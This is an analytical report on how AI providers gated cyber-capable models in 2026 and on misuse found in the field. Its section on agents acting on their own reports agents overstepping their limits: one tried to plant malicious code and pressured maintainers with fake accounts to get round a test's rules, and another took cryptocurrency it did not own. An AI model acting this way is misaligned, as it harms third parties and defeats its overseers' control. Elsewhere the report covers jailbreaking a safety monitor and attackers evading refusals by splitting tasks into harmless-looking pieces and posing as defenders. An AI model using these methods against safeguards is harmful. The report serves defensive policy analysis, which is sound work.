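OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates how the access levels differed by May. In its example, a user asks for a program that demonstrates a published flaw in a web framework. Standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers defensive help, such as a check for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the demonstration but declines to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialised work, builds a program to attack the live site.

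The printed request includes the website's address but no evidence that the user is authorised to attack it. OpenAI apparently relied on its earlier vetting, the user's agreement to its terms, and monitoring. Checking who owns the website would address the risk more directly.

### The Daybreak tiers

By August, many defenders were still getting high refusal rates from the leading companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That month, OpenAI reorganised trusted access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. The table shows the tiers as of the end of November.

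| Tier | Who can get it | Models with reduced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users, without special approval | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Earlier general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, plus GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Approved business and enterprise organisations | The Blue models, newer ones including GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

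Blue is for defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response, and Red is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and a purchase doesn't guarantee approval. Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell the access or build it into a product for customers. After approval, an administrator still has to turn on the access for particular users or projects.

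The difference between the tiers is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of whether models respond to advanced requests, such as developing an exploit chain or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
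| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the external filters, but the model's refusal training still blocks nearly all of these requests, so a criminal who obtained Blue access under false pretences would gain little on this kind of task. They might gain considerably more on tasks the model does not refuse, such as writing the demonstration in the May example. With Red, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI has approved the right organisations.

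OpenAI also has to prevent criminals from taking over approved accounts. It requires individual users to have a paid plan, stronger account security and at least one physical security key. The key is a small device that proves the user's identity at login with a credential nobody can copy to another device, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Existing users had until October 1 to comply, and they can lose access if they disable the protection. Organisations follow a separate process and, for GPT-6 Cyber, also have to list the internet addresses their requests may come from.

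Verification checks can fail. OpenAI says it corrected a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked those users to reapply. It does not say how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people it should have rejected.

These rules are much stricter than those of February, when logged-in users had the advanced abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex by default. Individuals can no longer apply for reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI used to verify people after their behaviour looked risky, and now verifies them before giving them the capability. This is reasonable for a more dangerous model, because an agent may do serious damage before its user accumulates enough strikes.

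### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Through a verification programme, Anthropic gives verified users fewer safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models and access to its less restricted Mythos models. According to Anthropic, the programme was free in July 2026 and had a single level, which covered only Opus and Sonnet. Three tiers replaced that level in October. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as it stood in early December.

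| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
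| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals verify their identity with a government ID and possibly a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. A testing firm can qualify through a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm that has neither must have at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

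Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service so nobody can use it), and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty research, in which companies reward people who report flaws. Work for clients needs a separate application for approval. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

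Approval also comes with continued monitoring. An approval email from September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the user to the purposes described in the application, and Anthropic can narrow or revoke the permission if the user does something else. The programme generally requires Anthropic to retain users' data, except for some organisations that already have an exemption. Without this requirement, Anthropic could have the most difficulty monitoring the users it restricts least.

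An honest organisation can still fail to qualify for access. In October, Anthropic said it considered an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Confirming an applicant's identity does not establish who else might use the model.

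### The June 2026 limits on Claude Fable 5

Governments can also restrict access. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within days, after the Amazon researchers reported their method of bypassing its safeguards, the Trump administration ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. The order applied even to those inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, reports that the order cited national security and also covered Mythos 5.

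Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, not just those the restriction covered. It probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, since an ordinary account doesn't require proof of citizenship. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor and former White House adviser, thinks the administration really wanted a complete shutdown.

The models were still offline on June 16, when Stokel-Walker's article appeared. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 with the stricter classifier. The shutdown was presumably over by the time Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5's safeguards in July, so it lasted at least several days and probably no more than a few weeks.

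Dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that they could slow down people trying to fix software before criminals attacked it. Stokel-Walker gives two examples of what such models can do for defenders. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one release of the Firefox browser. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found that Mythos could combine minor flaws and write code to test whether an attacker could exploit them.

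Mozilla got its result with an earlier model, so it indicates how useful this kind of tool is, not how much work the shutdown prevented. Defenders could also go back to other models, though these might find fewer flaws. Swire was more worried about critical infrastructure in allied countries, because the order singled out foreign users and an attack on an ally could also harm the United States.

The benefits are just as hard to measure. If Anthropic was right that other available models could find the same vulnerabilities, the order did little to stop attackers from finding them. But the administration may have been worried about what Fable 5 could do beyond the examples the Amazon researchers reported. A pause also gave Anthropic time to improve the classifier. Even so, a total shutdown is a crude response to a faulty safeguard, because it cuts off legitimate users such as Mozilla along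 with criminal gangs.

### Evidence that gating reduces harm

The best evidence would compare similar users or periods with and without an access restriction and count the resulting attacks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison. They also don't seem to have published how many people apply for their programmes, what share they reject, how many verified users they catch abusing the access, or how many requests they misroute. OpenAI's figures of "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams described its plans for expansion in April, not the number of applicants it had approved.

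There is better evidence that the restrictions change what users can do. The completion rates for the Daybreak tiers are a clear example, though a completed request may not produce a working attack. There is also some evidence about the monitor that supported access control for GPT-5.3-Codex. A fast classifier first picked out anything related to cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then classified whether it was harmful or high-risk.

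OpenAI tested the reasoning model on cases chosen to be difficult, including attacks that an earlier version had missed. The model caught 77.8 percent of the prompts it should have caught, and 37.1 percent of its flags on prompts were correct. It caught 88.8 percent of the coding model's answers that it should have caught, but 24.1 percent of its flags on answers were correct, so about three in four were mistakes. That proportion could be quite different in ordinary traffic.

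An identity check is also of limited use if people can get the same capability without it. OpenAI had outside testers spend 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the reasoning monitor. They found six that worked on all six target requests, an average of about one per 229 hours. The UK's AISI took about ten hours to develop one that worked on 77.8 percent of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. A skilled attacker might have found it easier to develop such a jailbreak than to obtain a false identity.

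OpenAI did not delay the launch over the jailbreaks its testers found, because it had other safeguards, such as account bans. It said it would fix the gaps, so these results don't show how secure the current tiers are. They do suggest that a provider should test the filter and the identity check together. Otherwise it might spend heavily on vetting applicants while attackers use the standard product.

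A hypothetical example shows what we could learn from the missing application figures. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 20 are criminals and the rest are legitimate defenders, and the checks reject 80 percent of the criminals and 3 percent of the defenders. The provider turns away 16 criminals and about 299 defenders, and gives four criminals access to a more permissive model. Whether this is worthwhile also depends on how many of the 16 rejected criminals find an equally good model elsewhere.

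### Objections and the companies' replies

The most basic objection to identity checks is that a verified professional can still be dishonest. OpenAI and Anthropic largely accept this, so they continue to monitor approved users and limit what they may do. Identity checks also make bans harder to evade, because the provider knows who the user is.

Companies that receive access also have to control which of their staff can use it. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that a vendor's approval doesn't make a business ready to use such a model. Anthropic's user caps help limit staff access. If an organisation using the Claude API exceeds its cap, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it removes enough users.

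Another objection is that these programmes shut out small defenders. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a developer who, in November, asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they worked on. Claude Code found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped the work. The developer objected to waiting several days for an exemption, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. They instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, to prove the flaw existed, fix it and confirm the repair.

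This is one angry account, and the post doesn't include the request that triggered the block. Anthropic says its ordinary models can review code and patch known issues, so blocking the fix would contradict its policy. An attempt to prove the flaw was exploitable may have triggered the block, since Anthropic lists validating exploits as work that might require verification. But developers often need to prove a flaw is exploitable as well as fix it. The safeguard delayed this developer and prevented no harm, and Anthropic lost the chance to monitor the rest of the work.

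Anthropic has since set a target of two days for decisions on Defense Access, down from seven business days for all applications in October. Anthropic says a contractor called Persona holds the identity documents and selfies, and may use them only for verification and fraud prevention. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems. This reduces the number of places the documents could leak from, but doesn't help people who are unwilling to share them.

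Developers who reach a model through another company's product can have more trouble. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software complained that Anthropic's safeguards blocked most of their prompts in Cursor, a code editor. Anthropic's form referred them to Cursor, which replied that it was working on access and would offer it to enterprise teams first. Anthropic now accepts applications through third-party platforms that provide an enrolment link.

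OpenAI has responded to the charge of exclusion by saying it wants to use objective criteria and automated checks, so that it doesn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI also offers subsidised access to non-profits, maintainers of open-source software and operators of critical infrastructure, though applying doesn't guarantee funding or access. These measures help with cost and arbitrary decisions, but individuals still can't apply for Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. An independent researcher who needs to develop exploits must join an approved organisation or use another company's model.

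Criminals can use other models too. Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls fail once capable models are widely available, and that even restricted models may leak or be copied. At the programme's launch, OpenAI predicted that many providers would soon offer capable models, including open-weight ones, and said it wanted defenders to get its best tools first.

On this view, access control is meant to give defenders a head start, which is a more modest and realistic aim than keeping the capability from criminals permanently. If AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap still holds, defenders have roughly that long to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model can find them as easily. They lose some of this time when approval is slow or a filter blocks their work. A two-week review would use up 7 to 12 percent of it, and an organisation that is never approved gets no head start.

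## Misuse seen in the field and the attacks of October 2026

Some attackers get past filters, monitors and identity checks. When a provider notices, it investigates, closes the accounts and sometimes publishes a threat report. These reports are the main public record of how people misuse code generation models.

### How providers find misuse

Providers look for misuse with automated tools and human investigators. For example, a classifier might flag an account, and an investigator would then read its logs to see what the user asked for and what the agent did. The investigator also looks for other accounts run by the same people, because closing only one of their accounts achieves little.

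Evidence linking accounts to an attacker often comes from outside the AI service. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose users tried to develop malware, including programs for stealing passwords. OpenAI connected the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. In another case, OpenAI (2025) found that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

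Outsiders sometimes provide the first lead on misuse. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates a Russian mercenary group, led the company to an account used to run an influence operation in the Central African Republic.

After banning accounts, providers often share indicators of compromise with other companies and the authorities. These are traces of an attack, such as the attackers' internet addresses and web domains, which defenders can block or search for in their own records. Indicators can go out of date quickly. One Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild any that was detected.

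Sharing matters because a single provider rarely sees a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Each company might see only a few harmless-looking steps.

### Zero data retention and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Investigators need logs, but under zero data retention the provider keeps none, so it can't compare a request with last week's. For example, one request to test whether a password works on a server looks like routine administration, but two thousand such requests in a day, for servers belonging to 30 companies, look like an attack. Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that its classifiers can recognise only across many requests.

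Stolen credentials are another problem. An API key is a long secret string that identifies software to a provider, and anyone who copies it can use it. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains, each of the thief's requests looks ordinary on its own. Identity checks don't help either, because the key belongs to a legitimate customer.

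When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days. This was difficult for many customers in regulated industries, where strict rules govern who may read material such as privileged legal documents. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until EFS was ready, so Anthropic temporarily gave up the ability to review their activity over a longer period.

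EFS entered public beta in November. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. An automated system examines a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or use stolen credentials. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case for the customer's security team. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's staff can read the conversations.

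This arrangement should work well if the attacker is a thief using a bank's stolen key or one of the bank's own employees. The bank wants to stop both, and its security team knows who should be doing what. It would work badly if the customer itself were malicious, because the people investigating the Safety Case might be the attackers. Malicious customers are presumably rare among the large companies EFS was designed for, but this would be a serious weakness if Anthropic offered the same arrangement to any customer.

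EFS may also miss attacks spread over several customers. Suppose an attacker sends 3,000 requests using keys stolen from 30 companies. A monitor that examined each company's storage separately would find only about 100 suspicious requests in each, mixed in with normal traffic. It isn't clear whether EFS can compare activity across customers, and the beta is too new to show how much misuse it catches.

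Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's automated review for customers with zero data retention, was in testing with early customers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Its alerts go to OpenAI, which can therefore act against a malicious customer but has less context than the customer's own staff to recognise a false alarm.

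### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

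The attackers built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and assigned them to several instances of Claude. They also pretended to be employees of cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote and ran exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Most of the tools it used were ordinary open-source penetration testing programs.

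People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to exploitation or the choice of which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of the requests. At the peak of its activity, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than a person could type them.

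Anthropic also gives two examples of how the work was divided. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. The operator therefore contributed about 1 to 14 percent of the combined time, which roughly fits the estimate. But Anthropic could see only the work that went through Claude, so the AI's share of the whole campaign was lower if the group did much of its planning elsewhere.

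Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and the authorities. Refusal training had failed to stop the group, and a filter that checked each task separately would have had little evidence of an attack. Monitoring over a longer period did detect the group, but only after the attackers had broken into several organisations and stolen data. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so we can't tell how long detection took.

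Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It sometimes reported finding working passwords when it hadn't, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. This was an obstacle to full automation in 2025, but providers cannot rely on it as models improve.

The account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its monitoring worked. The account is still fairly strong evidence that a hosted coding agent did most of the technical work in real break-ins, because Anthropic had records of the agent's actions.

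### What 832 banned accounts were doing

A single campaign can't show what misuse usually looks like. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

About two-thirds of the users (560) had worked on malware. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, had used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Most misuse in this group was therefore preparation for an attack rather than work inside a network. Four-fifths of the users had misused Claude Code, but they were no riskier on average than those who used only the chat interface or the API.

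Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of users with at least a medium score rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the period to 56.1 percent in the second. The espionage group got the maximum score even though it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it connected them into a largely automated operation.

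The rise in scores could mean that attackers were using AI for more dangerous work. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it could also mean Anthropic had become better at finding dangerous users. They found more requests for work inside networks, which supports the first explanation, but better detection could have produced that increase too.

The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques used, so the study probably overrepresents long and elaborate projects. The finding that two-thirds worked on malware applies to these accounts, not to cyber misuse in general.

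### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table summarises five of the cyber cases.

| Operation | Targets | Harm before Anthropic stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly linked to government or defence in Ukraine and Europe | Emails from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
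| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Technology companies, an airline, an energy company and others | More than a terabyte of data from one company, and data belonging to about 200 customers of another |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company, and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia |
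| Russian-speaking extortionist | Hotel booking and financial companies, then about 30 AI companies | API keys for several AI providers, stolen from an AI vendor |
| French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated attacker) | 42 organisations connected with European politics | Internal access to at least 14 of them, and 12 to 26 gigabytes of data |

Anthropic rarely states how or exactly when it detected these operations, so it's hard to judge which safeguard worked. In all five cases, serious harm occurred before Anthropic acted. That doesn't show that Anthropic usually acts too late, because it chose the most notable cases to report, and an account it bans before any harm occurs is less notable.

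The attacks were often very fast. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, which leaves little time for human review.

Several of the attackers used stolen API keys, which gave them free computing power and made their activity appear to come from the keys' owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. Monitoring customers for unusual behaviour would probably have helped more than stricter identity checks.

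Access control did better in other respects. The extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic reports that all of them failed. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards than the older models in these cases. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months covered, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

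Anthropic believes that attacks on this scale would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Case reports are weak evidence for this claim of uplift because nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. The hacktivist, for example, may have been a very good programmer. But the cases show that small groups, and sometimes individuals, can now run many break-ins in parallel.

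In October 2025, OpenAI gave a more restrained assessment. It had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams, influence operations and cyberattacks. It saw attackers adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster, but did not see them gaining new offensive abilities from its models (OpenAI, 2025).

Some misuse of code generation has little to do with hacking. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage posts on several social media platforms. Such a request looks much like one from a marketing agency, so a malware filter would be unlikely to catch it.

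In May 2026, Google reported what it believed was the first case of an attacker using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. A criminal group had planned to use the exploit in a mass attack, but Google found it first, which may have prevented the attack. According to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google doesn't believe the group used Google's Gemini model.

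Google relies on classifiers, protections inside the model and account closures to prevent misuse of Gemini. None of these could have stopped a group that used another company's model. Google was able to find the exploit because it also investigates break-ins and researches threats outside its AI products. Providers that don't do this would depend more on their own logs and on tips.

Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, summarises Google's September findings that both criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate and expand attacks. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift towards autonomous attacks.

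We cannot tell from any of these reports how much misuse goes undetected. If a provider bans 900 malicious accounts in a year, there may have been 1,000 in total or 9,000, and we could not work out which from the 900 it banned.

Cases discovered by outsiders could give a rough estimate of a provider's recall, the share of attacks it detects. Suppose investigators who help hacking victims trace 50 attacks to one provider's model, and the provider had already flagged 30 of them. Its recall for that type of attack would be about 60 percent. This estimate would leave out attacks that nobody traced, but it would be better than counting bans.

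### Black October

In October 2026, companies and governments disclosed so many security incidents that experts began calling the month "Black October". Lake (2026) notes in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that some involved attackers using AI, while others resulted from ordinary human error.

The broadest figures come from a Reuters survey of 16 companies that investigate break-ins, sell security technology or insure against attacks. BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that most of them saw a dramatic rise in breaches, and that many put the increase between 30 and 100 percent. The Israeli company Sygnia said it turned away as many victims on October 29 alone as from January to June. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, reported a threefold increase in requests to investigate suspected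 breaches.

An increase reported by this many companies is probably real, but its size is uncertain because some compared October with the same month in 2025 and others with the rest of 2026. For example, if a company handled 10 breaches in October 2025, an average of 16 a month from January to September 2026, and 20 in October 2026, the increase is 100 percent by the first comparison and 25 percent by the second.

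Requests for help can also rise faster than break-ins. A victim that Sygnia turns away may call several other companies, and each may count the request. News of a serious flaw prompts organisations to check their systems, and some will find break-ins that happened months earlier. The companies surveyed may also benefit from exaggerating demand for their services, although a company that is turning customers away has little need to do so.

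#### What AI contributed

One campaign gives fairly good evidence of AI's role. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a hacker launched a group of agents on September 25 and left them to attack more than 1,200 websites over the following weeks. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The AI cost about $5,000, or roughly $4 per website attacked and $50 per successful break-in.

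Cybersecurity researchers discovered the campaign and told Reuters that the hacker had used DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. They knew what the AI had cost, so they probably had access to some of the hacker's records. The use of Claude Code suggests that the hacker used Claude models but doesn't prove it, because Claude Code can also run on other companies' models. Yu and colleagues used it with a DeepSeek model in their trial.

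Lake describes a major case from almost the same weeks, in which a hacker used ARTEX, an agentic penetration-testing tool. The two articles may describe the same campaign, so anyone counting incidents from news coverage could easily count it twice.

The evidence is thinner for other incidents. In mid-October, the founder of OpenCode, an AI coding platform, said that an autonomous model had been attacking the company's systems for 48 hours. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4 percent of its users and spent some users' money. An agent could attack continuously for two days, but so could conventional automated tools. On October 29, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Reuters mentions the theft alongside breaches that people have attributed to AI, but we can't infer from this how much AI contributed.

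AI also contributed to the month's attacks indirectly. Researchers used AI models to find two flaws, both about ten years old, in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. In response, some European governments took websites offline on October 21. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had not seen anyone exploit the flaws by that day, but on October 26 it confirmed that attackers were exploiting them and gave federal civilian agencies until October 29 to fix their systems.

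Finding a flaw so that the software's makers can repair it is legitimate defensive work, so even a perfect safeguard against misuse would have allowed it. Attackers who learned about the flaws from public reports could have exploited them with or without AI. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Fortune that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit but had not made repairs any faster. He thinks AI may eventually speed up repairs.

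Some people now suspect AI whenever a large system fails. In November, Microsoft's email, US air traffic and several large banks had major outages within five days. The explanations given were a network upgrade, ageing equipment and a software bug, but Oathout and colleagues note that many people asked whether AI attacks were responsible. Early accounts of the October attacks may well contain similar mistakes.

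#### Which safeguard failed

Alfano and colleagues write in their introduction that models with strong cyber abilities led to the general rise in attacks. They cite another publication for this and don't test it in their experiments. Even if they are right, we can't infer from the rise which safeguard failed, or whether any safeguard on a hosted model failed.

In an invented example, attacks rise from 100 in September to 150 in October. Of the extra 50, 25 exploit the PHP flaws with conventional tools, 15 use open-weight models, and ten use hosted models. Only the last ten indicate a failure of a hosted provider's safeguards. In each of those, a filter may have missed a harmful request, the attacker may have had a stolen key, or a monitor may have raised a flag that nobody read in time.

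The 1,200-website campaign is hard to diagnose for the same reason. The hacker may have given DeepSeek the tasks that Claude refused, in which case Claude's refusals worked but made little difference to the victims. Or Claude may have done most of the hacking without the filters catching it. Anthropic and DeepSeek could check by matching their logs with the times of the break-ins. Without that, we know that the safeguards as a whole were insufficient, but not which one a provider should improve.

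### Incidents caused by agents acting on their own

News reports often call an attack "autonomous" whether a criminal launched the agents or the agents broke the rules on their own. The 1,200-website campaign was misuse, because a person gave the agents a harmful goal, even though that person had little to do afterwards.

Other incidents that came to light around the same time had no malicious user:

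- In July, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 could not solve a test set by the UK's AISI within the rules. It tried to put malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainers, who refused the code.
- An OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency from a wallet it did not own to pay the fees for a coding task. The money was on a test network and had little real value.
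- A Claude model working on a statistics project for Anthropic collected vote totals from a Georgia state website without anyone asking it to. The data was public, and the model did not access the voter registration system.

The July break-in at Hugging Face also belongs in this category. According to an August 2026 investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, the agents involved came from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. To Hugging Face, the break-in would have looked much like an attack by criminals.

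The users in these incidents were researchers doing their jobs, so banning users would not have prevented any of them, though stronger barriers around the agents might have. Joseph Steinberg, a cybersecurity consultant, argues that developers should test agents only on machines with no internet connection. AISI has said it will run such tests offline until it has better controls. Steinberg also thinks an AI's owners should face criminal charges if the AI hacks someone.

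Counting these incidents as misuse would make filters and account checks look less effective than they are. But some monitoring can help with both problems. Pogorelec reports that EFS can also flag agents that go beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into a database. The customer's staff would then have to find out whether a person told the agent to do it.

### Attackers' use of open-weight models

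The 1,200-website campaign, which used DeepSeek, is the clearest example here of attackers using an open-weight model. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune that attackers can choose open models that are about as capable as closed ones. These may be harder to set up but are cheaper. Oathout and colleagues also found in their tests that open models are more permissive.

Misuse is probably more common than the known cases suggest. An attacker who runs a model on their own machine leaves no provider logs, so investigators may find only the finished malware. They often struggle to tell from a program whether AI wrote it, let alone which model did. Public case reports will therefore tend to feature hosted models such as Claude, even if attackers use open-weight models just as much.

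An attacker can also pay a company to run an open-weight model for them. The hacker behind the 1,200-website campaign may have done this, since the researchers measured the cost in tokens and hosting companies usually charge by the token. A company that hosts a model can keep logs and close accounts, even if it didn't develop the model. So to judge whether an attack could have been monitored, we need to know where the model ran, not just that it was DeepSeek.

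How much attackers gain from open-weight models depends on how far those models trail closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months, at the upper end of AISI's estimate from earlier in the year. By Epoch AI's estimate, an attacker in October 2026 could download a model about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models of March or April.

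That is already enough to do a good deal of harm. The espionage group that Anthropic detected in September 2025 used an even older model. In the RAND retest, Anthropic models available in April 2026 solved every challenge. However, an open-weight model that matched them on average might still do worse in a long attack, because the gap between models can be different in practice than on tests.

Attackers still seem to value closed models. They steal API keys for them, and one repeatedly tried to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not released. They would have less reason to do this if open-weight models met all their needs. But a stolen key also gives attackers free computing power and helps hide their identity, so the thefts are only modest evidence that they need the extra capability of closed models.

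Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that powerful open models could make devastating cyberattacks widespread and said that governments may need to restrict their distribution. Others argue that these models help defenders more, citing Hugging Face's use of one to analyse the attack on its systems when a closed model refused. The cases so far show that both attackers and defenders use open-weight models, but they are too few and too selective to determine who benefits more.
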